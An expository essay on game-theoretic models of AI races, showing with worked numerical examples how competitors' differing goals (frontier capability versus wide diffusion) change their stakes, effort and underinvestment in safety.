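# How Different Goals Change Safety Incentives in an AI Race

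## The question and the basic model of a race

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, companies or states work to raise their chance of winning a prize that advanced AI would bring, or their share of it. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of that work is about safety. Testing a system before release, studying how it fails and holding back an ability that looks dangerous all take time that a competitor could use to get ahead. When all the competitors cut safety work for this reason, the risk of a catastrophe rises for bystanders as well as for themselves.

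Most published models give every competitor the same goal, but real competitors may want different things. Suppose one competitor has a *frontier goal* and defines winning as having the most capable AI system first. The other has a *diffusion goal* and defines winning as the widest and most productive use of AI, at home or abroad. Does this difference make a catastrophe more or less likely than if both had the same goal?

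Different goals could plausibly make the race safer or more dangerous. If the two competitors want different things, perhaps each can get what it wants while being careful. But wide use of AI requires capable AI, so perhaps the competitor with the diffusion goal still races to the frontier and also rushes deployment. Choosing between these arguments requires a model of what each competitor gains, what it risks and what it expects the other to do.

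### What a race model contains

The players can be companies or countries. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start with states racing to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology.

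Each player chooses how to divide its resources between speed and safety. *Safety effort* is the time, money, computing power or restraint that a player uses to lower the chance of harm, giving up some speed or performance to do so. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the resource is chips. A lab divides them among serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research, so using more for one leaves fewer for the others.

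Some kinds of safety don't involve this trade-off. Companies lose customers when their products visibly fail, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should induce considerable investment in safety. Competition can even produce too much safety research, if that research pays better than other kinds. According to the paper, research on catastrophic risks is what gets neglected. One piece of evidence is the growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Race models are about this neglected part of safety.

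The model also includes a prize and a rule that connects performance to the chance of winning it. A race is highly *decisive* when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

The players also share the risk of a disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) recalls that in 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Whichever side built the bomb first would probably have a decisive advantage in the war, but a mistake would kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, resolved to stop if the calculated odds of vaporizing the earth were above roughly three in a million. They were slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls that degree of precision "pure fantasy", since the real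 question was whether the physicists had the right model of fusion at all. Compton was deciding how much extinction risk to accept for a chance at victory, as every player in a race model does. That risk depends on the carelessness of the most reckless player in Polborn's model, and on the winner's in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

The last part of the model is its prediction, an *equilibrium*, which is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. All the competitors may still prefer a different set of choices that none of them can reach alone. A race can also have more than one equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is moderate, racing at full speed and pausing to let safety catch up are both equilibria, so the same two firms could end up in either.

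### Too little safety, and two reasons for it

Calling a race unsafe requires a standard of comparison, usually the *joint optimum*, which is the set of choices the competitors would make if they decided together for their combined benefit. *Underinvestment in safety* means less safety effort than in the joint optimum. Gan points out that the best deal for the labs doesn't account for consumers or for catastrophe losses beyond the labs' own stakes, so competitors could reach their joint optimum and still run more risk than the public would accept.

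Competitors fall short of the joint optimum for two reasons, and an example with invented numbers helps distinguish them. In it, two identical competitors each decide how many safety steps to skip.

- Each skipped step brings a competitor's system forward, which is worth 2 points to it whoever wins.
- Each skipped step also improves its odds of winning the prize. That is worth another 4 points to it and costs its rival 4.
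- A competitor that skips *n* steps adds *n*²/2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100 points. So skipping *n* steps carries an expected loss of *n*²/2 points for the competitor that skips them, and the same again for its rival.

If the two decide jointly, the 4 points cancel out, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If both skip *n* steps, each gets 2*n* − *n*² points, which is highest at *n* = 1, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent.

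If each competitor instead decides alone, but a lottery awards the prize, speed brings no advantage. Each competitor weighs its gain of 2*n* against its own expected loss of *n*²/2 and skips two steps, which raises the risk to 4 percent. The entire increase comes from the *hazard externality*, the part of the risk a competitor creates that falls on others and so doesn't affect its decision.

Finally, when the contest for the prize is brought back, each skipped step is worth 6 points, and each competitor maximizes 6*n* − *n*²/2 by skipping six steps. The chance of catastrophe is 36 percent. Each competitor ends up 24 points worse off than if neither had skipped anything, but neither can do better by acting alone, because restoring one step would lose it 6 points and save only 5.5.

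| Arrangement | Steps each skips | Chance of catastrophe | Points each ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decision | 1 | 1% | +1 |
| Separate decisions, prize by lottery | 2 | 4% | 0 |
| Contest, but each counts the rival's losses too | 3 | 9% | −3 |
| Contest, each counts only its own losses | 6 | 36% | −24 |

The share of the extra 35 percentage points that is due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 32 points, from 36 to 4 percent. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 9 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it by only 8 points. The order matters because the effects of the two sources multiply. A competitor that bears half the damage it risks acts as if every reason to hurry were twice as strong, and the prize is one of those reasons. Gan separates the two sources in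 the same way and finds the same dependence on order in a model of three AI labs.

The split matters for competitors with different goals because compatible goals can shrink the 4 points that each skipped step takes from the rival, but don't by themselves reduce the damage to others. In this example, two competitors with nothing to fight over would still skip two steps each, instead of the one they would skip if they decided jointly.

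### A race in which every firm wants the same thing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a full model of a race between firms with identical goals. Each firm wants to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls "doom". Putting more resources into safety slows the firm down.

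The main result is that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes with a higher risk of doom. A simple example, again only an illustration, suggests why. The firms have 100 units of speed divided equally between them, and only the safety of the first system to arrive matters. With two firms, one more unit of speed raises a firm's chance of being first by about half a percentage point, and its safety work counts in the half of cases where it wins. With ten firms, the same unit adds about nine-tenths of a point, while the firm's safety work counts in one case out of ten. Each firm therefore has more reason to put resources into speed rather than safety. A small firm also has a small safety budget, so each unit in it may do more good, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the net effect is a shift toward speed.

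This result does not carry over to every race. A year earlier Polborn, one of the three co-authors, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that two competitors are the worst case and adding more makes each of them less reckless, at least when the prize is small relative to the catastrophe. Players in that model keep their strength as others join, because they do not share a fixed pool of resources, but each gains less from taking risks. In a version where the chance of winning is proportional to strength, a player that makes its technology one percent stronger by loosening its restraints gains a quarter of a percentage point in a field of two and less than a tenth of a point in a field of ten. Labs in Gan's model also keep their own computing power when new ones enter. If the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs share it, each lab races harder as the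 field grows. If every new lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down, although total risk still rose in all the cases Gan calculated. Whether more rivals mean less safety therefore depends on how each new rival affects resources and risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race to build AGI although it has negative expected value even for the firm that builds it. When the market is smaller, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

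A firm can rationally build AGI even when it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, and doom costs every firm 400 no matter who causes it. If there are few firms and the risk of doom is 10 percent, a firm that builds AGI expects 90 − 40 = 50. If more firms enter and push the risk to 25 percent, the builder expects 75 − 100 = −25. A lone firm with a system that dangerous would leave it switched off. A firm with rivals can't avoid the risk that way, because one of them will build AGI. If a rival does, the firm expects −100, so it would rather build and expect −25. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where two of the three co-authors work, that firms suffer a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

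The size of the catastrophe does not affect this decision. If the damage doubles to 800, the firm expects −125 from building and −200 from not building, so it still comes out 75 ahead by building. The doubling only lowers the break-even risk, above which racing has an expected loss, from 20 percent to about 11 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy AGI at an expected loss, and reports that the region gets wider as the shared damage grows. This reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which a terrible enough outcome makes everyone hold back.

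I don't expect deterrence to fail everywhere, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing. The difference is in what a firm can achieve by stopping. In the arithmetic above, a firm that stops hands AGI to a rival and leaves the danger unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms watch each other and can pause or resume at any moment, so a firm that pauses can count on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms decide once and for all, so they cannot respond to each other in this way. Racing at an expected loss is therefore a serious possibility where rivals cannot see or respond to each other's restraint, but I would predict it less confidently where they can.

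The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical market size. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. Below the cutoff it also lowers the risk of doom, because firms put some of it into safety, but above the cutoff it raises the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower and safer course, since its rivals should slow down in response. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less.

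### From one goal to two

These firms all want the same prize, and that assumption has to change. The first step is to set out the payoffs: what winning is worth to a competitor with a frontier goal or a diffusion goal, and what that competitor still gets if its rival wins safely. The difference between these two amounts is the competitor's *stake*, which can differ between the two sides. The next step is to solve the contest for a single prize with unequal stakes, to see whether the more eager competitor makes the other race harder or back off. Shared risk comes after that, because the effect of one eager competitor depends on whose carelessness can cause the catastrophe.

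A diffusion goal may also be a second prize, which a competitor can win without being first to anything. It may make copying the leader more attractive than racing it. Neither side can directly observe the other's goal, so each acts on a belief about it that may be wrong. These points should come before the evidence on what the United States and China count as winning and how much effort each puts into safety.

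## Turning a definition of winning into payoffs

A race model represents a goal as a set of numbers. Suppose one country has a frontier goal. It values being first to the most capable system at 100 points and being second at 20, because a good system is worth little to it without the lead. Another country has a diffusion goal. It values being first at only 60, because even the best system does little for the country until hospitals and factories use it. It values being second at 40, because it can still put AI to use, though later and perhaps with the leader's technology. All numbers for these two countries, here and below, are illustrative.

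| Country | Value of being first | Value of being second | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier goal | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Diffusion goal | 60 | 40 | 20 |

A country's incentive to race depends on its stake, the difference between its payoffs for first and second place. The frontier country's stake is four times as large as the other country's, even though its payoff for coming first is less than twice as large.

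Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out why for workers who compete for a fixed prize. Each worker invests in skill, which costs *C* and brings a chance *P* of winning. The winner gets *W*₁ and the loser *W*₂, so a worker expects

*P*·*W*₁ + (1 − *P*)·*W*₂ − *C* = *W*₂ + *P*·(*W*₁ − *W*₂) − *C*.

The worker gets at least *W*₂, win or lose. More skill only raises *P*, the chance of winning *W*₁ instead, so the worker gains by investing in skill until the resulting rise in *P*, multiplied by *W*₁ − *W*₂, no longer covers the extra cost. If an employer adds 50 to both prizes, nobody tries harder, though more workers may decide to enter. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills haven't changed. The president's high salary gives everyone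 lower down a reason to work.

In the earlier example, two competitors each decide how many safety steps to skip, and the contest made each skipped step worth 4 points. That value corresponds to a stake of 80 if each skipped step raises the chance of winning by five percentage points. With a stake of 20, the contest adds only 1 point per skipped step, and earlier arrival adds another 2, for a total of 3. The frontier country, with a stake of 80, therefore still skips six steps, while the diffusion country, with a stake of 20, maximizes 3*n* − *n*²/2 and skips three.

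If a catastrophe would destroy the value of second place, that value matters again, because a country that would do well in second place has more to lose. Models of shared catastrophe capture part of this with *enmity*, which measures how bad a rival's safe victory would be, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a catastrophe.

### Wanting AI, and wanting it before the rival

A country may want advanced AI soon even if it has no rival. Economists who study competition in research and development (R&D) distinguish this reason to hurry from the stake.

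Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm earns if it invests in research minus the profit it earns if it doesn't. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow used this difference to compare a monopolist with a firm in a competitive market. Say a new process would earn either of them 100, and the monopolist already earns 70 from the old one. The monopolist would gain 30 by inventing the process, while the competitive firm, which has no existing profits to replace, would gain 100. Arrow concluded that a monopolist has the weaker incentive when no rival could invent the process. But if a rival could invent it first and make the old one obsolete, the monopolist would earn nothing by coming second, so being first instead of second is worth 100 to it.

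The *profit incentive* is the gain from having the technology at all, here 30. The *competitive threat*, which is the same as the stake, is the gain from having the technology when the rival would otherwise have it, here 100. *Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1989) argues that technological competition between firms, or between countries, depends on the relative strength of these two incentives.

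A country's profit incentive depends on what its position is worth today. If the frontier country's position is now worth 50 and the diffusion country's is worth 10, both gain 50 by getting advanced AI first. Losing to a rival takes the frontier country from 50 to 20 but the diffusion country from 10 to 40. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) studies races in which a firm can benefit from its rival's discovery in this way, and finds that the usual results about R&D may not hold. For example, industry leaders develop major innovations only if imitation is difficult.

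Firms can still have a reason to make an effort when the stake is zero. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, gives a numerical example with two identical firms and a winner's prize of 0.23. If the loser gets nothing, each firm chooses an effort of 0.1667, and the discovery takes three years on average. If the loser can copy at once and also gets 0.23, the stake is zero. Each firm's effort then falls to 0.0726, less than half as much, and the average wait grows to about seven years. The firms still make some effort because both want the discovery to happen.

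If the two firms decided jointly, they would choose 0.0853 in the first case and 0.1290 in the second. Deciding separately, they do almost twice as much research as they would jointly when the loser gets nothing, and little more than half as much when the loser gets everything. Research in this model harms nobody, so slow progress is only a loss. In an AI race, where some of the speed comes from reducing safety, a slower pace would also have a benefit.

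Doraszelski's model also shows how a firm responds when its rival speeds up. If losing is worse than staying in the race, the firm speeds up too. If losing is better, it slows down and lets the rival do the work. A diffusion goal that makes second place nearly as good as first gives a country more reason to wait.

A larger stake doesn't guarantee a larger effort, though. *Races of Research and Development between Firms with Different Incentives to Innovate* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) compares a firm with the higher profit incentive to a firm with the higher competitive threat. When research spending comes in indivisible units, the firm with the higher profit incentive invests at least as much as the other. When extra spending has smoothly diminishing returns, which firm invests more can depend on how impatient the firms are relative to how productive their research is. A very large training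 run may be closer to the indivisible case, because a lab either pays for it or doesn't. A country focused on diffusion that greatly needs AI could then spend as much on the run as a country determined to be first.

### Goals about relative power

Some goals refer to the rival from the start. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a geopolitical AI race by giving each of two economies the objective

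*U* = *m*(own) − *ψ*·*m*(rival),

where *m* is capability and *ψ* is the *rivalry coefficient*. The coefficient is the amount of its own capability that a country would give up to take one point away from its rival. At *ψ* = 1 only the gap between the two counts, and at *ψ* = 0 the country doesn't care how capable its rival is. Catalini and colleagues assume that *ψ* is positive, and they apply the same coefficient to competing AI labs.

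The coefficient *ψ* determines a country's stake, which is the difference between its payoffs from leading and from following. Suppose the leader ends up with a capability of 100 and the follower with 60. A country then gets 100 − 60*ψ* if it leads and 60 − 100*ψ* if it follows, so its stake is 40·(1 + *ψ*). With *ψ* = 1 the stake is 80, the same as for the frontier country. A stake of 20 requires *ψ* = −½, which lies outside the published model. That value would describe a country that gains half a point from every point of its rival's capability, perhaps because it can buy what the rival builds.

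A positive coefficient fits most military goals, as well as a frontier goal that means staying ahead. It needn't imply aggression. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states try to preserve their relative power because they have to look after their own security, not because they want to dominate. A positive coefficient fits a domestic diffusion goal badly, since an AI system that helps doctors in one country doesn't become less useful when doctors elsewhere get one too. The goal of selling AI abroad falls in between, because a rival's sales can displace a country's own. The wording of a policy won't settle which case applies, since two governments may both call for AI in every factory when one wants to raise living standards and the other wants to outproduce a rival.

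Catalini and colleagues conclude that both sides reduce alignment, the match between what AI systems do and what people intend, to the lowest workable level. In their model, each additional point of a country's own capability is worth one point to it, whatever the value of the rivalry coefficient *ψ*. The objective has no term for catastrophe, because they treat defeat by a rival as the immediate danger and misalignment as a prospective one. If alignment slows capability down, even a country with *ψ* = 0 would reduce alignment to the minimum, so the rivalry coefficient isn't what produces the result.

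Here, *ψ* changes how much the two countries gain from the risk they take. When both gain a point of capability, each is better off by 1 − *ψ*, so at *ψ* = 1 neither benefits from the risk. The coefficient affects a country's own choices only if capability decides who gets the lead, as in the calculation of the stake, or if the country can hold its rival back.

### The rescaling rule

A competitor with a small stake behaves like one with a large stake that finds effort more costly and catastrophe more terrible. Leaving out the value of second place, which doesn't affect the choice here, write a competitor's expected payoff as *V*·*P* − *C* − *D*·*R*. *V* is the stake, *P* the chance of winning, *C* the cost of effort, *D* the loss in a catastrophe and *R* the chance of one. Halving the stake gives

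½*V*·*P* − *C* − *D*·*R* = ½·(*V*·*P* − 2*C* − 2*D*·*R*).

The ½ in front of the bracket scales every option's payoff equally, so it doesn't change which option is best. Halving a competitor's prize is therefore equivalent to doubling both its cost of effort and its cost of catastrophe. "Prize" here means the stake, which is the difference between the value of first place and the value of second. If the frontier country's value for first place falls from 100 to 50 while second place stays at 20, its stake falls from 80 to 30, a cut of more than half.

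The diffusion country has a quarter of the frontier country's stake, so it acts like a frontier country for which everything else counts four times as much. In the example with the safety steps, multiplying its payoff of 3*n* − *n*²/2 by four gives 12*n* − 2*n*². Each step now brings 4 points from the contest, as for the frontier country, and 8 points instead of 2 from earlier arrival, while a catastrophe takes away 400 points. The best choice is still three steps. Multiplying only the loss from catastrophe would give 6*n* − 2*n*² and a wrong prediction of one and a half steps.

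The rule lets researchers apply models of competitors with different costs to competitors with different goals. It also means that an observer may not be able to tell from a country's choices in the race whether it moves carefully because it cares less about winning or because it fears disaster more.

### One winner, or a market to divide

A goal also determines how much a small lead changes the prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes markets in which the first inventor earns a large premium, so payoffs jump with the time of discovery. Arriving a day earlier can then decide who gets almost all of the prize. A frontier goal of being first creates the same kind of jump.

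*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a clearly defined goal state is part of what makes something a race. For example, every government wants economic growth, but "there is no GDP race". The paper adds that losing would be much less frightening if AI didn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to overpower everyone else.

Wide use of AI resembles economic growth more than a finish line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they are put into practice, which holds back economic acceleration. If the sceptics are right, a lead of several months in capability may bring a much smaller lead in use.

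Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe an example in which two firms split a market. The first firm to enter has all the customers until the second arrives, and then keeps a share that depends on its head start. With no head start, each firm gets half. By their formula, the first firm keeps 52 percent of the market with a head start of 0.1 units of time, 70 percent with one unit and 82 percent with two. The second firm has lower costs because production technology has improved by the time it enters. Depending on the balance between these advantages, firms may enter much earlier than a firm without rivals would, or the second firm may end up better off than the first.

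The intensity of a race depends on how much a small lead raises a competitor's chance of winning the prize, or its share if the prize is divided. Dividing the prize does not by itself make the race less intense, because a competitor that cares only about the average result values a 60 percent chance of the whole prize the same as a certain 60 percent of it. If early customers never switch supplier, a small lead could matter as much in a contest for market share as in a contest for a patent.

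### Three comparisons

Do different goals ease the race? The answer depends on which pair of equal goals serves as the comparison. The safety-step example, allowing for half steps, gives these results:

| Stakes of the two countries | Steps each skips | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 6 and 6 | 36% |
| 80 and 20 | 6 and 3 | 22.5% |
| 50 and 50 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 20.25% |
| 20 and 20 | 3 and 3 | 9% |

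Different goals can seem to make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which pair of countries is the starting point. The risk is 36 percent with two frontier countries, each with a stake of 80, and 9 percent with two diffusion countries, each with a stake of 20. With one country of each type, it is 22.5 percent, which is lower than in the first case and higher than in the second. The risk differs mainly because the total of the stakes differs.

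Comparing stakes of 80 and 20 with stakes of 50 and 50 isolates the effect of unequal stakes, because the average is the same. In this *same-average comparison*, the risk is slightly higher with unequal stakes, at 22.5 percent instead of 20.25 percent. The countries skip nine steps in total in both cases, but each further step a country skips adds more risk than its last, so skipping six and three is riskier than skipping four and a half each.

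That result depends on the example's assumption that neither country reacts to the other. If the diffusion country stopped trying to catch up, or the frontier country relaxed because its rival was hardly trying, unequal stakes could be safer than equal stakes with the same average.

The effect of lowering one country's stake helps answer whether to persuade a frontier-minded government to care less about being first. If the worry is instead that a country content with wide use will become alarmed and join the race for the frontier, the relevant effect is that of raising one stake. Neither effect shows whether a mismatch of goals is good or bad in itself, though people often draw that conclusion from them.

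### Common errors

A country's incentive to beat its rival depends on its stake, the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing, which is easy to confuse with the size of the prize. Suppose new forecasts convince the diffusion country that AI will add 100 points to its economy whoever develops it first. Its payoff from winning rises from 60 to 160 and its payoff from losing rises from 40 to 140, so its stake is still 20. The forecasts may make the country want AI sooner, but they give it no new reason to beat its rival.

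A diffusion goal can still mean a large stake. If the country believes that the first supplier will lock in customers around the world, it might value first place at 60 and second place at 5, which makes its stake 55.

The rival's carelessness can also be counted twice. A government may fear a rival's victory partly because it expects the rival to cause an accident. The harm from such an accident belongs under the risk of catastrophe, and the stake covers only what the government would lose if the rival won safely.

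Finally, a state and its firms are separate players. *Patent Races, Product Standards, and International Competition* (Jensen and Thursby, 1991) models a race in which a domestic firm wants profit, while its government also cares about consumers. In 1988 the US Federal Communications Commission required high-definition television to work with existing broadcasting channels. The rule kept out a working Japanese prototype unless its makers adapted it, and gave more time to the American firm Zenith, whose version existed only in theory.

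But consumers lose if a better foreign product arrives and they can't use it. That gives the government a reason to drop such a rule later, so firms may not believe it will last. The FCC had already reversed a decision on color television in the 1950s, after a superior system appeared.

The same split can occur in an AI race. A government might be content to come second as long as its industries get good AI, while its leading lab expects to lose its investors if it comes second. Unless the government sets binding rules, the lab decides how much testing to skip, so the model should use the lab's stake.

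## Solving a race for one prize when the stakes are unequal

In the safety-step example, each skipped step raised a country's chance of winning by five percentage points, whatever its rival did. In most contests, the value of extra effort depends on the rival. *Effort* means whatever a competitor spends or sacrifices to go faster, including the safety work it skips. A country gains little by speeding up if its rival has given up or is making far more effort than the country can match. A model of unequal stakes therefore has to let each side react to the other. The version here leaves out catastrophe for now.

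### From a research race to a lottery

The starting point is the model of competing inventors in *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979). Each firm pays a sum *x* at the start and gets a random completion date. Paying more makes an early date more likely, and the firm with the earliest date wins the prize. The dates follow an exponential distribution, so a firm that hasn't succeeded after a year is as likely to succeed in the next month as it was in the first.

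In Loury's own version, the prize is a stream of income and the returns on research eventually diminish. Suppose instead that the prize *V* arrives all at once, and that a firm's chance of success per unit of time equals what it paid. Firm 1 then expects

*V*·*x*₁/(*r* + *x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁,

where *r* is the interest rate at which it discounts later income. The fraction combines the firm's chance of finishing first, *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), with the share of the prize's value that survives the wait, which averages (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/(*r* + *x*₁ + *x*₂).

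If *r* = 0, waiting costs nothing and the second factor disappears. That leaves

*V*·*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁.

This is a Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying. It works like a lottery in which each unit of effort counts as one ticket. Somebody always wins, so the value of second place is guaranteed and *V* is the stake.

Loury's firms are identical, but the lottery is easy to solve for countries with different stakes *v*₁ and *v*₂. One more unit of effort raises country 1's chance of winning by *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)². The country keeps adding effort until the gain from the last unit equals its cost of 1, and its rival does the same:

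*v*₁·*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1 and *v*₂·*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *x*₁/*x*₂ = *v*₁/*v*₂, so a country with four times the stake makes four times the effort. Putting this ratio back into the first equation gives

*x*₁ = *v*₁²·*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂)² and *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *v*₁·*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂).

The frontier country, with a stake of 80, exerts an effort of 12.8, and the diffusion country, with a stake of 20, exerts 3.2. An extra unit of effort would raise the frontier country's chance of winning by 1.25 percentage points, because it already wins four times out of five. The same unit would raise the diffusion country's chance by 5 points. Multiplying each gain by that country's stake gives 1 in both cases.

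Setting *r* to zero removes any reason to hurry except the rival. With a positive *r*, country 1 gains from an extra unit of effort in proportion to

*F*·*r* + (*F* − *S*)·*x*₂,

where *F* and *S* are its values for first and second place, and its position before the discovery counts as zero. The first term is the profit incentive, weighted by impatience. The second is the stake, weighted by the rival's speed. As an illustration, take the values from the earlier table, 100 and 20 for the frontier country and 60 and 40 for the diffusion country, and set *r* at 5. The frontier country's effort rises from 12.8 to 18.8, and the diffusion country's falls from 3.2 to 2.2, since its rival will now probably make the discovery soon. That much impatience is considerable, as the wait costs about a fifth of the prize's value. The rest of the calculations keep *r* at zero to isolate the effect of the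 stakes.

### When the higher effort always wins

In the lottery, a country that makes a quarter of its rival's effort still wins one time in five. In an *all-pay contest*, the country that makes the greater effort wins for certain, and both bear the cost of their efforts. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, place both contests in a family in which country 1 wins with probability

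*x*₁^*γ*/(*x*₁^*γ* + *x*₂^*γ*).

The exponent *γ* measures decisiveness. The lottery has *γ* = 1, and the contest approaches the all-pay version as *γ* grows without limit.

No pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium in the all-pay contest. If the diffusion country always spent 5, the frontier country would spend slightly more and win every time. The diffusion country would then do better to spend slightly more still, or nothing at all. In equilibrium, both countries must therefore randomize their spending. Governments rarely set research budgets at random, but the randomness can represent secrecy, where each country knows how its rival tends to behave but not how much it is spending this time.

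Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied such contests between lobbyists with unequal stakes, and Baye and colleagues credit them with the solution. If *v*₁ is the larger stake, the two competitors behave as follows:

- The one with the larger stake picks its effort at random between 0 and *v*₂, with every amount equally likely.
- The one with the smaller stake makes no effort at all with probability (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/*v*₁. Otherwise it picks from the same range in the same way.

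When the stakes are 80 for the frontier country and 20 for the diffusion country, the diffusion country stays out three times out of four. When it does take part, an effort of 10 wins half the time, so the expected gain of 10 points equals the effort. Every other effort up to 20 also breaks even, so the country has no reason to prefer one to another. The frontier country expects 60 points from any effort in that range. An effort of 20 wins for certain, and an effort of 10 wins 87.5 percent of the time.

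The competitor with the larger stake exerts an average effort of *v*₂/2. The other exerts the same average effort when it takes part, which it does with probability *v*₂/*v*₁, so its overall average is *v*₂²/(2·*v*₁).

### Why one side gives up and the other relaxes

Here are both contests for four pairs of stakes, with averages for the all-pay contest. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the efforts because of rounding.

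| Stakes | Efforts in the lottery | Total | Efforts in the all-pay contest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 25 | 25 and 25 | 50 |
| 50 and 20 | 10.2 and 4.1 | 14.3 | 10 and 4 | 14 |
| 80 and 50 | 18.9 and 11.8 | 30.8 | 25 and 15.6 | 40.6 |
| 80 and 20 | 12.8 and 3.2 | 16 | 10 and 2.5 | 12.5 |

The *discouragement effect* is the tendency of a weaker competitor to make less effort because its rival is stronger. In the lottery, two frontier countries that each have a stake of 80 will each make an effort of 20. Suppose one of them then adopts a diffusion goal, and its stake drops to 20. If its rival's effort stayed at 20, its first unit of effort would give it about a 5 percent chance of a prize worth 20. That expected gain is about one unit, no more than the effort itself, so it might as well stop. But if it stopped, the frontier country could win with almost no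 effort and would reduce its own. The diffusion country would then gain by competing again, and the efforts settle at 12.8 for the frontier country and 3.2 for the diffusion country.

Whether a competitor speeds up or slows down when a rival speeds up depends on which of them is making the greater effort. In Loury's model, a firm speeds up if its own chance of success per unit of time is greater than *r* plus its rivals' combined chance, and slows down if it is smaller. In the two-country lottery, the frontier country therefore increases its effort when the diffusion country does, while the diffusion country reduces its effort when the frontier country tries harder.

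So the effect on effort depends on whose stake rises. If the diffusion country becomes alarmed about losing and its stake rises from 20 to 50, both countries make more effort. Total effort rises from 16 to 30.8 in the lottery and from 12.5 to 40.6 in the all-pay contest. In the latter, the frontier country's average effort rises from 10 to 25 although its own goal has not changed.

Raising the larger stake has a weaker effect, increasing total effort in the lottery but reducing it in the all-pay contest. Suppose the diffusion country's stake stays at 20 and its rival's rises from 50 to 80. In the lottery, the rival's effort rises by 2.6 and the diffusion country's falls by 0.9, so total effort rises from 14.3 to 16. In the all-pay contest, total effort falls from 14 to 12.5.

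The fall happens because the diffusion country now stays out 75 percent of the time instead of 60, while the frontier country still spends 10 on average, even though it is more eager to win. The frontier country never has a reason to spend more than 20, since the diffusion country won't spend more than the prize is worth to it. If the diffusion country kept taking part as often as before, the frontier country would now find it worthwhile to spend the full 20 every time and make sure of winning. The diffusion country would then do better to stay out. The two are back in equilibrium once the diffusion country stays out often enough that the frontier country no longer gains by always spending 20.

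In both contests, total effort is at most the smaller stake, though in the all-pay contest this holds only on average. Even if a frontier country valued victory at a million points, a two-country race against a diffusion country with a stake of 20 would bring a total effort of no more than 20. This limit depends on patience. In the example with *r* at 5, the total was 21 because the frontier country also wanted the technology soon for its own sake.

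### Small differences and large ones

In the safety-step example, total effort was the same for equal and unequal stakes with the same average. When the countries react to each other, unequal stakes reduce total effort. Changing the stakes from 50 and 50 to 80 and 20 lowers it by 36 percent in the lottery and by 75 percent in the all-pay contest.

Smaller differences in stakes reduce effort much less in the lottery than in the all-pay contest. If the stakes are 55 and 45, total effort in the lottery is 24.75, only 1 percent below its level with equal stakes. In the all-pay contest it drops from 50 to 40.9. With an average stake of *m*, the all-pay total is *m*·*v*₂/*v*₁, so even a slight inequality reduces it noticeably. The lottery total falls by a fraction (*d*/*m*)², where *d* is the distance of each stake from the average. For 55 and 45, that fraction is (5/50)², or 1 percent.

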